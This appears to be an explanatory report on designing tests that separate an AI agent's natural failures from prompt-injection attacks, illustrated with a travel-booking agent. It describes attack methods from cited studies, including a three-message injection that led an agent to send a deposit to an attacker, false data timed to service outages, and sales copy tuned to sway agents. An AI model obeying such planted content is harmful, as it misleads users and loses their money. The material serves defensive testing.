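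When VentureBeat compared four developers in 2026, only Anthropic gave attack success rates by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later added injection results to its card for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had a low failure rate against attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates against those that arrived through tools and outside content.

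### Limits that automation weakens

Skill used to be an important limit, but it is the one that automation most clearly removes. Hofer and colleagues ran their searches with two models writing the attacks and changed nothing else. When GPT-5 replaced the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attack writer, the success rate against GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7% for general texts, which a criminal could reuse most widely, but only from 2.8% to 4.5% for texts tailored to one task.

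These searches were also far from optimal. The model that judged progress was badly calibrated, and only 29% of its predictions of success against GPT-5 were right. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write attacks, which spoiled about 47% of the results before the researchers' adjustments cut this to about 23%. Refusals can therefore slow an attacker down, but they don't reliably stop one.

Attacks already cost little. One search for a general text took about 2.4 hours, and one for a tailored text about 0.6 hours. Suppose a dishonest hotel owner earns £20 from each misdirected booking. A tailored text that works 5% of the time on one traveller earns £1 on average, which may not be worth the effort. A general text with the same success rate, on a page that 1,000 agents read each month, earns £1,000 a month. The competition's organisers paid under $5 in prize money for each successful attack,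 which is another rough measure of cost, though it excludes the hours people put in.

The need to look ordinary will probably also become less of a limit on attackers, because language models write fluent reviews and emails at almost no cost. Secrecy about the model or the defence will hinder attackers less too, wherever outsiders can use the agent and watch what it does.

Better models can also increase the effort an attack takes. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 took about two months, and it means that an attacker needs more attempts for the same result. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 on the same test (20.0% against 20.8%). These figures don't show whether attacks will become cheaper faster than models become harder to fool. A limit on effort is therefore a poor permanent boundary for a test, and works better as a setting that the tester states,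 varies and revises as prices fall.

### Limits that can last

Limits on where an attacker can write are more durable, because ordinary software enforces them. A hotel reviewer can't edit the hotel's own listing or rewrite a tool's description, even with a better language model. CaMeL and similar designs depend on this kind of limit. These limits can still fail suddenly, for instance if someone steals a password or the developer connects the agent to a new source. Testers have to recheck the list of writable channels after every such change, but they don't have to predict how skilled attackers will become.

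The limit on what an attacker can see may last nearly as long. A traveller's request and the rest of the inbox are private. The competition removed this limit by showing participants the conversation so far and telling them which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call its results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. This holds for how much the attackers knew but not for how hard they tried, since people with more time might have found more attacks. A real attacker may also get several turns, while the competition allowed only one.

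Limits on the number of attempts constrain an attacker only if they cover practice as well as the final attack. A booking site can restrict attempts on its live pages by allowing one review per stay and closing suspicious accounts, but it can't stop a hotel owner from testing thousands of drafts on a private copy of the page. The limit is stronger for a company's internal assistant because outsiders can't run it. They must either test on the live assistant, where each failed attempt lands in an employee's inbox and someone may notice it, or practise on a public model and hope the attack carries over.

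Some of the newest tests come closer to these conditions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest that pays people to find injections against agents in commercial use. These agents have the safeguards that real attackers would have to get past, whereas most laboratory tests use a model alone or with one experimental defence. Gray Swan has also held several more rounds of its competition since late 2025, because results become outdated as models and attacks change.

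## How to separate natural failures from attacks in a test plan

A developer who has decided how strong an attacker to test against still has to plan tests for both natural failures and attacks. Tests for natural failures need conditions to appear about as often as they do in real use, while attack tests need the most effective content that a particular attacker could write, however rare it is. If the plan mixes the two, the results show neither how often the agent fails in ordinary use nor how well it resists that attacker.

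Security guidance already makes a similar division. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, lists attackers separately from user errors, equipment failures and natural disasters, according to a summary in The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*. The procedure below extends this division to the individual fields that an agent reads. It combines steps whose precedents come from separate studies.

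1. List every channel and the fields within it.
2. Mark who can write each field and what it would cost them.
3. Search under a naturalness constraint, with honest content in every field. Fields that nobody hostile can write need no other search.
4. For each possible attacker, search the fields they can write over their whole feasible set, and leave the rest of the environment natural.
5. Report the natural result and the attack results separately, each with its assumptions.

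### Who can write each field

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, offers a precedent for the first step. It treats web pages, uploaded documents and emails as hostile, but exempts vetted document collections with controlled access. However, a whole channel is often too coarse a unit, because one hotel page can contain the booking site's buttons, the hotel's description, guests' reviews and an advertisement.

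*Prismata*, a defence for web agents, sorts a page's content by whether it comes from the site's developer, its users, businesses it hosts, or outsiders such as advertisers. It infers the origin from cues in the page's code, such as a heading that reads "Reviews", so testers could automate much of the second step. *WAInjectBench* (2025) separates attackers who own a website and can change anything on it from those who can only post there, and treats someone who has broken into the site as an owner. Neither estimates how much effort an attacker would need to change each field.

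For the travel agent, the first two steps might produce this table, in which the costs are illustrative:

| Field | Who can write it | Cost to an attacker | Attack search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares from the airline's data service | The airline | A break-in at the airline | None |
| Buttons and tick-boxes on the booking site | The site's owner | A break-in at the site | None, if the developer trusts the owner |
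| Hotel description | The hotel's owner | A free account | Any text the form accepts |
| Guest review | Anyone who has completed a stay | One night's stay | Any 500 characters that a moderator would pass |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Almost nothing | Any message that gets past the spam filter |
| Comparison tool's replies | The tool's operator | Publishing a tool | Any reply, chosen after seeing the query |
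| Comparison tool's description | The tool's operator | Publishing a tool | Any description, including later versions |

Each "none" is an assumption that the developer should state, because someone could break into the airline or the booking site.

The tester should also note where the agent will use each field. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the same string can be acceptable in a comment and unacceptable in an approval field. For example, a stranger's bank details do far more harm in a payment form than in an inbox summary.

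### Running the two searches

The natural search covers every row of the table, because honest people write most hotel descriptions, reviews and emails. It also varies ordinary faults. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) imitates timeouts and service errors simply, by rejecting 0%, 10% or 30% of an agent's tool calls at random. A developer with logs could instead use the real tools' failure rates, and could limit the search with Roger's seed constraint.

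The attack search should start from an attacker instead of a field, because one attacker may be able to write several fields. A hotel owner can edit the hotel's description, pay for a stay in order to post a review, and email a guest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built copies of over 50 services and searched for attacks across emails, tools and other routes. One attack used three harmless-looking messages. An email added a task to update the user's emergency contact, a Slack message added a task to send that contact a deposit, and a calendar note contained an instruction to work through the to-do list. The agent changed the contact to the attacker and sent the money. A search that changed one field at a time would have missed this attack.

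The search should cover implausible as well as plausible text in the fields the attacker controls. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues tested agents that bought and sold coffee beans. In 1,000 ordinary negotiations between two copies of GPT-5, the seller never made a loss. The researchers then had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining strategies, many of them absurd. One buyer claimed that a "vanishing gradient", a problem in training neural networks, made it mathematically impossible to pay more than $3 a bean.

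GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations against buyers using these strategies, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so in 17.1%. Both models had handled familiar tactics such as appeals to authority well, so a search limited to normal haggling would probably have found fewer failures. But these buyers negotiated with the seller over several turns, which gave them more freedom than someone writing a hotel review has.

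Everything the attacker cannot write should stay natural, and the tester should run each case with and without the attack. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) pairs clean and misleading versions of each task, changing only a chart and keeping the workflow, available actions and scoring the same.

Running the same trips with an honest review and then a hostile one keeps the tester from blaming the attacker for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the travel agent books the wrong hotel on 30 of 1,000 trips with the honest review and on 110 with the hostile one. The hostile review has then added about 80 wrong bookings. If the attacker wants guests for one particular hotel, the attack success rate should count only bookings at that hotel.

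### Reporting two results

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested airline customer-service agents on 20 requests that broke the airline's rules, such as cancelling a ticket that was not eligible for cancellation. One simulated user just made the request. Another planned a deception to get around the rules, for example by citing a medical reason and not mentioning that the ticket was a basic economy fare. GPT-4o broke the rules in 42.5% of runs with the plain user and 70.0% with the strategic one. The attack came from the user rather than the environment, but the study is a precedent for running the same tasks with and without strategy and publishing both figures.

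Chen and colleagues also separate ordinary tasks from attacks, and attacks by outsiders from attacks by users. The ordinary tasks measure how useful the agent is, which is only part of what a natural test should cover.

A failure rate pooled across natural and attack trials depends on how many of each the developer runs. An agent that fails 10 of 10,000 natural trials and 200 of 1,000 attack trials has a pooled failure rate of 1.9%. If the developer runs another 1,000 attack trials with the same result, the pooled rate rises to 3.4%, although the agent has not changed.

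A report on the travel agent could instead read:

- *Natural failures:* 3 wrong bookings per 10,000 trips, assuming that requests, pages and outages resemble last year's.
- *Hostile reviewer:* at least 9% of trips, with one 500-character review, 1,000 practice runs and no knowledge of the request.
- *Hostile tool operator:* at least 40% of trips, with control of the comparison tool's description and replies, and sight of every query.

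The attack figures are marked "at least" because a better search might find a better attack. A reader with an estimate of the attack share can use the mixture formula to combine the natural and attack results, and can redo the calculation when the estimate changes. A pooled rate doesn't allow this, because the separate results can't be recovered from it.

### Attackers who see the request

The reviewer and the tool operator also need different searches, because the reviewer has to choose a text before the traveller makes a request. In the earlier notation, where *g(n, x)* is the chance that the attacker's content *x* succeeds when everything else is *n*, an attacker who must commit in advance can achieve at most

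max<sub>*x* in *A*</sub> E<sub>*n* ~ *P*</sub>[*g(n, x)*],

while one who sees *n* before choosing can achieve

E<sub>*n* ~ *P*</sub>[max<sub>*x* in *A*</sub> *g(n, x)*].

The second figure is never smaller, because the best text for each case succeeds at least as often as any text chosen in advance.

An agent might receive one of three equally likely requests: the cheapest hotel, the best-reviewed hotel, or the hotel nearest the conference. One text always misleads the agent on the first two requests and never on the third. Another works only on the third. A reviewer who has to pick one text will choose the first and succeed 2/3 of the time. A tool operator can match the text to each request and succeed every time.

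Many attackers will know something about the request but not everything. *Prismata* allows for attackers who work out an agent's task by tracking its browsing. This knowledge helps only if it changes which text they would use. In the example, learning whether the traveller wants the nearest hotel raises the success rate from 2/3 to 1. Learning only whether the traveller wants the cheapest hotel leaves it at 2/3, because the attacker still can't tell the other two requests apart.

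Seeing the request gives an attacker only a limited advantage when a few texts are enough to cover all requests. If requests fall into *m* types, and one text is best for every request of the same type, seeing the request multiplies the success rate by at most *m*. With ten types and a 0.5% success rate for the best single text, an attacker who sees each request succeeds at most 5% of the time. An attacker who posts reviews can sometimes do as well without seeing the request, by posting two reviews with different texts. The number of fields an attacker can fill is therefore part of the threat model.

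To test a committed attacker, the developer should search for a text on one set of trips, then measure its effect on new trips without changing it. Searching again for each trip is the right test for the tool operator, but using that result for the reviewer would overstate the danger, giving 1 instead of 2/3 in the example.

### Attacks timed to an outage

An attacker can also wait for an ordinary fault. Suppose the travel agent checks the comparison tool's prices against the airline's data service, which is unavailable 1% of the time. A false fare misleads the agent 2% of the time when the service is working and 60% when it is not. A tool operator who always lies succeeds in about 2.6% of bookings (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60%), while one who lies only during outages succeeds in 60% of attempts.

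Over 10,000 bookings, an operator who always lies causes about 258 wrong bookings, while one who waits causes only 60. But the one who waits tells 100 lies instead of 10,000, so waiting is the better strategy if each lie risks exposure. The operator can find out when to lie by querying the airline's service.

A developer who tests faults only with honest content, and attacks only with every tool working, will never observe the 60% figure and cannot work it out from the separate results. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested agents on more than 15,000 cases with one family of fault each and a smaller set with combined faults. It concluded that results on the harder fault alone do not predict results on the combination. These tests did not include attacks, but there is no obvious reason for combinations with an attack to be more predictable. The attack search should therefore include ordinary faults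 at their natural rates, and the report should give the attack success rate during each common fault as well as the average.

Some attackers can cause a failure without waiting for it to occur naturally. For example, Google found a web page of endless text that could make an agent time out whenever the page's owner wanted. A fault that an attacker can cause belongs in that attacker's feasible set, regardless of how often it occurs naturally.

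### Checkouts designed to trick shoppers

The procedure relies on distinguishing honest from hostile content, but some content, such as *dark patterns*, is hard to classify. Dark patterns are interface designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a checkout page with travel insurance already selected. Researchers disagree about how to categorise them. *Harness Matters* (2026) lists deceptive design beside prompt injection as an attack on web agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contrasts dark patterns with attacks optimised only for agents, although it also defines a dark pattern by its designer's intention to deceive or manipulate.

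Their experiment shows that tricks aimed at people can work better on agents. It used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real ones. The user could always complete the task without falling for the trick. Six agents attempted each task ten times, and 200 people did a sample of the tasks. On the generated sites, the tricks worked on agents between 59.6% and 78.5% of the time, and on people 31.0% of the time. When the researchers removed the tricks from these sites, no agent made the unwanted choice.

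The gap between people and agents depended on the trick. Hidden extras, such as an item already in the basket, worked on people 54.5% of the time and on agents between 50.0% and 86.2%. False signs of popularity, such as a notice that many people are viewing an item, worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents between 60.0% and 94.1%.

Language models designed the tricks on the generated sites, and the researchers tested and revised the tricks only once to avoid tailoring them to an agent. Results on real sites were similar, at 55.0% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people, so the generated pages alone don't explain the agents' weakness.

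Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models fell for the tricks more often. In one family of models, the rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. But the smallest completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so it may sometimes have failed before reaching a trick.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found a lower rate with different tricks. They built four websites with 14 dark patterns they could switch on and off, and ran six agents on them. With one pattern present, agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. Some patterns that failed alone worked in combination with others. Real sites often combine them. In a 2024 review that Ersoy and colleagues cite, consumer-protection agencies found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined, and more than one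 on 67%.

A naturalness constraint that excluded all content written to cause an error would exclude most of these sites, so it is more useful to separate trials by how the tester chose the content. If the tester recorded a checkout page from a real site and uses it at its real frequency, the trial belongs in the natural search, even if the page's designer meant to mislead shoppers. If the tester then revises the page until it fools the agent, the trial belongs in the attack search, with the site's owner as the attacker.

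### Sales copy written for AI readers

Sellers have always written to persuade, and some now write for AI systems that recommend products, a practice called *generative engine optimisation*. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested the effect of adding text to product pages on how four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, ranked the products. The added text moved the chosen product to first place in 80.3% of cases and into the top five in 91.4%.

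Such text need not contain an instruction. *GEO-Bench* (2026) has a language model write up to 60 words of sales copy for one product and revise them according to how the product ranks. The copy must read naturally and avoid words such as "best" or "recommend". *SCI-Defense* (2026) notes that such persuasive copy gets past filters for harmful content and for garbled language, and that it uses appeals that marketing researchers have catalogued for decades, including invented urgency and comparisons with rivals.

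*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this *judgment manipulation* and distinguishes it from tricking an agent into treating data as a command. It proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on content relevant to the task. A tester could check this by rewriting every hotel's description in the same plain style without changing the facts. If the travel agent then picks a different hotel, the original wording influenced its choice. This check would not catch a false claim, such as an invented refund offer.

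*Prismata* excludes fake reviews from its defence, calling them a platform moderation problem that predates web agents. That division of responsibility may be fair, but fake reviews can still lead an agent to book a traveller into the wrong hotel, so the test plan needs to cover them.

As with dark patterns, existing sales copy belongs in the natural search, and copy the tester has tuned against the agent belongs in the attack search. The boundary will move once many hotels use tuned copy, because any new sample of real pages will then contain it. The tester should therefore report the natural result with the date the pages were collected.

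### Notices to crawlers and quoted attacks

Many of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues counted were defensive, such as requests not to train on a page and tests that reveal bots. Some of these tests appear in sign-up pages and other forms. If the travel agent encounters one while filling in a hotel's special requests box and includes the required word, the hotel will receive a strange message in the guest's name. Google warned that even a helpful notice about how to summarise a page could easily become malicious if it added misinformation.

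These notices belong in the natural search at their measured frequency. They are hard to score because an agent that respects a request not to copy a page may be behaving correctly. A test should count a failure only when the agent does something that its user would reject or that it has no right to do.

Articles about prompt injection often quote real examples. Khodayari and colleagues left these out of their count, but a test plan should include such articles in the natural search, because an agent that obeys a command quoted in a news article has failed without an attacker. The failure also suggests that the agent is vulnerable to attack, since an attacker could present a planted instruction as a quotation.

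### Author, intention and optimisation

Testers could try to settle these cases with a single criterion: an outsider wrote the content, the writer meant to change what an AI system does, or someone optimised the content against agents. Each criterion gives wrong answers:

| Criterion for an attack | Harmless content it includes | Dangerous content it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider wrote it | An honest hotel's description, or an article that quotes an injection | A planted instruction in a template that the developer's own staff copied |
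| The writer meant to change what an AI system does | A request not to train on a page | A pre-selected insurance box aimed at human shoppers |
| Someone optimised it against agents | A page reorganised so that agents can find its cancellation terms | A crude planted instruction that nobody tested |

A narrower definition of intention, such as meaning to harm the user, would exclude a request not to train on a page, but it would also miss a bot-detection form that causes a legitimate booking agent to fail. Intention is also hard to observe. The judge in *GEO-Bench*, a language model, has to infer a text's purpose from the text alone.

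A writer can produce the effect of an attack without intending one. A hotel chain might test 1,000 versions of its page and keep the one that brings in the most bookings. If many of its visitors are agents, that version may work because it confuses them, without anyone at the chain knowing.

The criteria are more useful when each informs a different decision. Before testing begins, a developer can find out who is able to write to each field, so authorship should determine which fields get an attack search. Evidence of optimisation shows whether past frequencies will be a good guide, since someone who tunes a text against the agent will probably change it when the agent changes. Intention matters most after the developer has found a real case and must decide whether to report a fraud, block a seller or just fix the agent.

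### Triage of a single failure

When a search finds a failure, the developer has to decide which result it affects and how urgently to fix it. It helps to ask whether the conditions that caused the failure could arise naturally, whether someone could create them deliberately, and whether anyone would gain from doing so.

The tester can check whether the failure could arise naturally by running the agent on new natural cases similar to the one that failed. If the agent also makes wrong bookings from other honest emails that write dates the same way, users will probably encounter the failure. If it happens only with one exact wording, it may be a product of the search.

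The table of fields shows whether someone could place the content. For an attack to be possible, a single attacker must be able to write everything the failure requires, at the right time. A hotel reviewer cannot cause a failure that needs both a false fare from the airline and a hostile hotel review, unless the reviewer can wait for the airline to send a wrong fare by accident.

To judge whether anyone would gain, the developer should name a person and a benefit. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* (Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart) describes attackers by capability, intent and targeting, and the last two help answer this question. Nakash and colleagues point out that an agent can fail without the attacker succeeding. For example, a dishonest customer may persuade an agent to cancel a ticket, but the agent may enter the wrong details and cancel nothing. If nobody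 would profit from a failure, it is a lower priority, but it could still be an attack, since many of the instructions planted on the web for agents are pranks.

Five failures of the travel agent show how the answers combine:

| Failure | Unprompted? | Placeable? | Gain? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves travel insurance selected at checkout | Yes | Yes, by the booking site | Yes | Count in the natural result and add an attack search |
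| Reads 03/06 in an email as 6 March | Yes | Yes, by any sender | Rarely | Count in the natural result |
| Picks a hotel because of one strange 40-word review | No | Yes, by a guest | Yes | Count in the attack result |
| Stops with an error after reading a certain review | No | Yes, by a guest | Perhaps a rival hotel or a prankster | Count in the attack result, at lower priority |
| Books twice after one exact set of timestamps from the airline | No | No | No | Set aside |

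The developer should keep a record of failures that they set aside, because who controls the data and who could profit from a failure can change. If the travel agent later gets its flight data from a reseller instead of the airline, the reseller can choose the timestamps and may earn a commission on the second booking.
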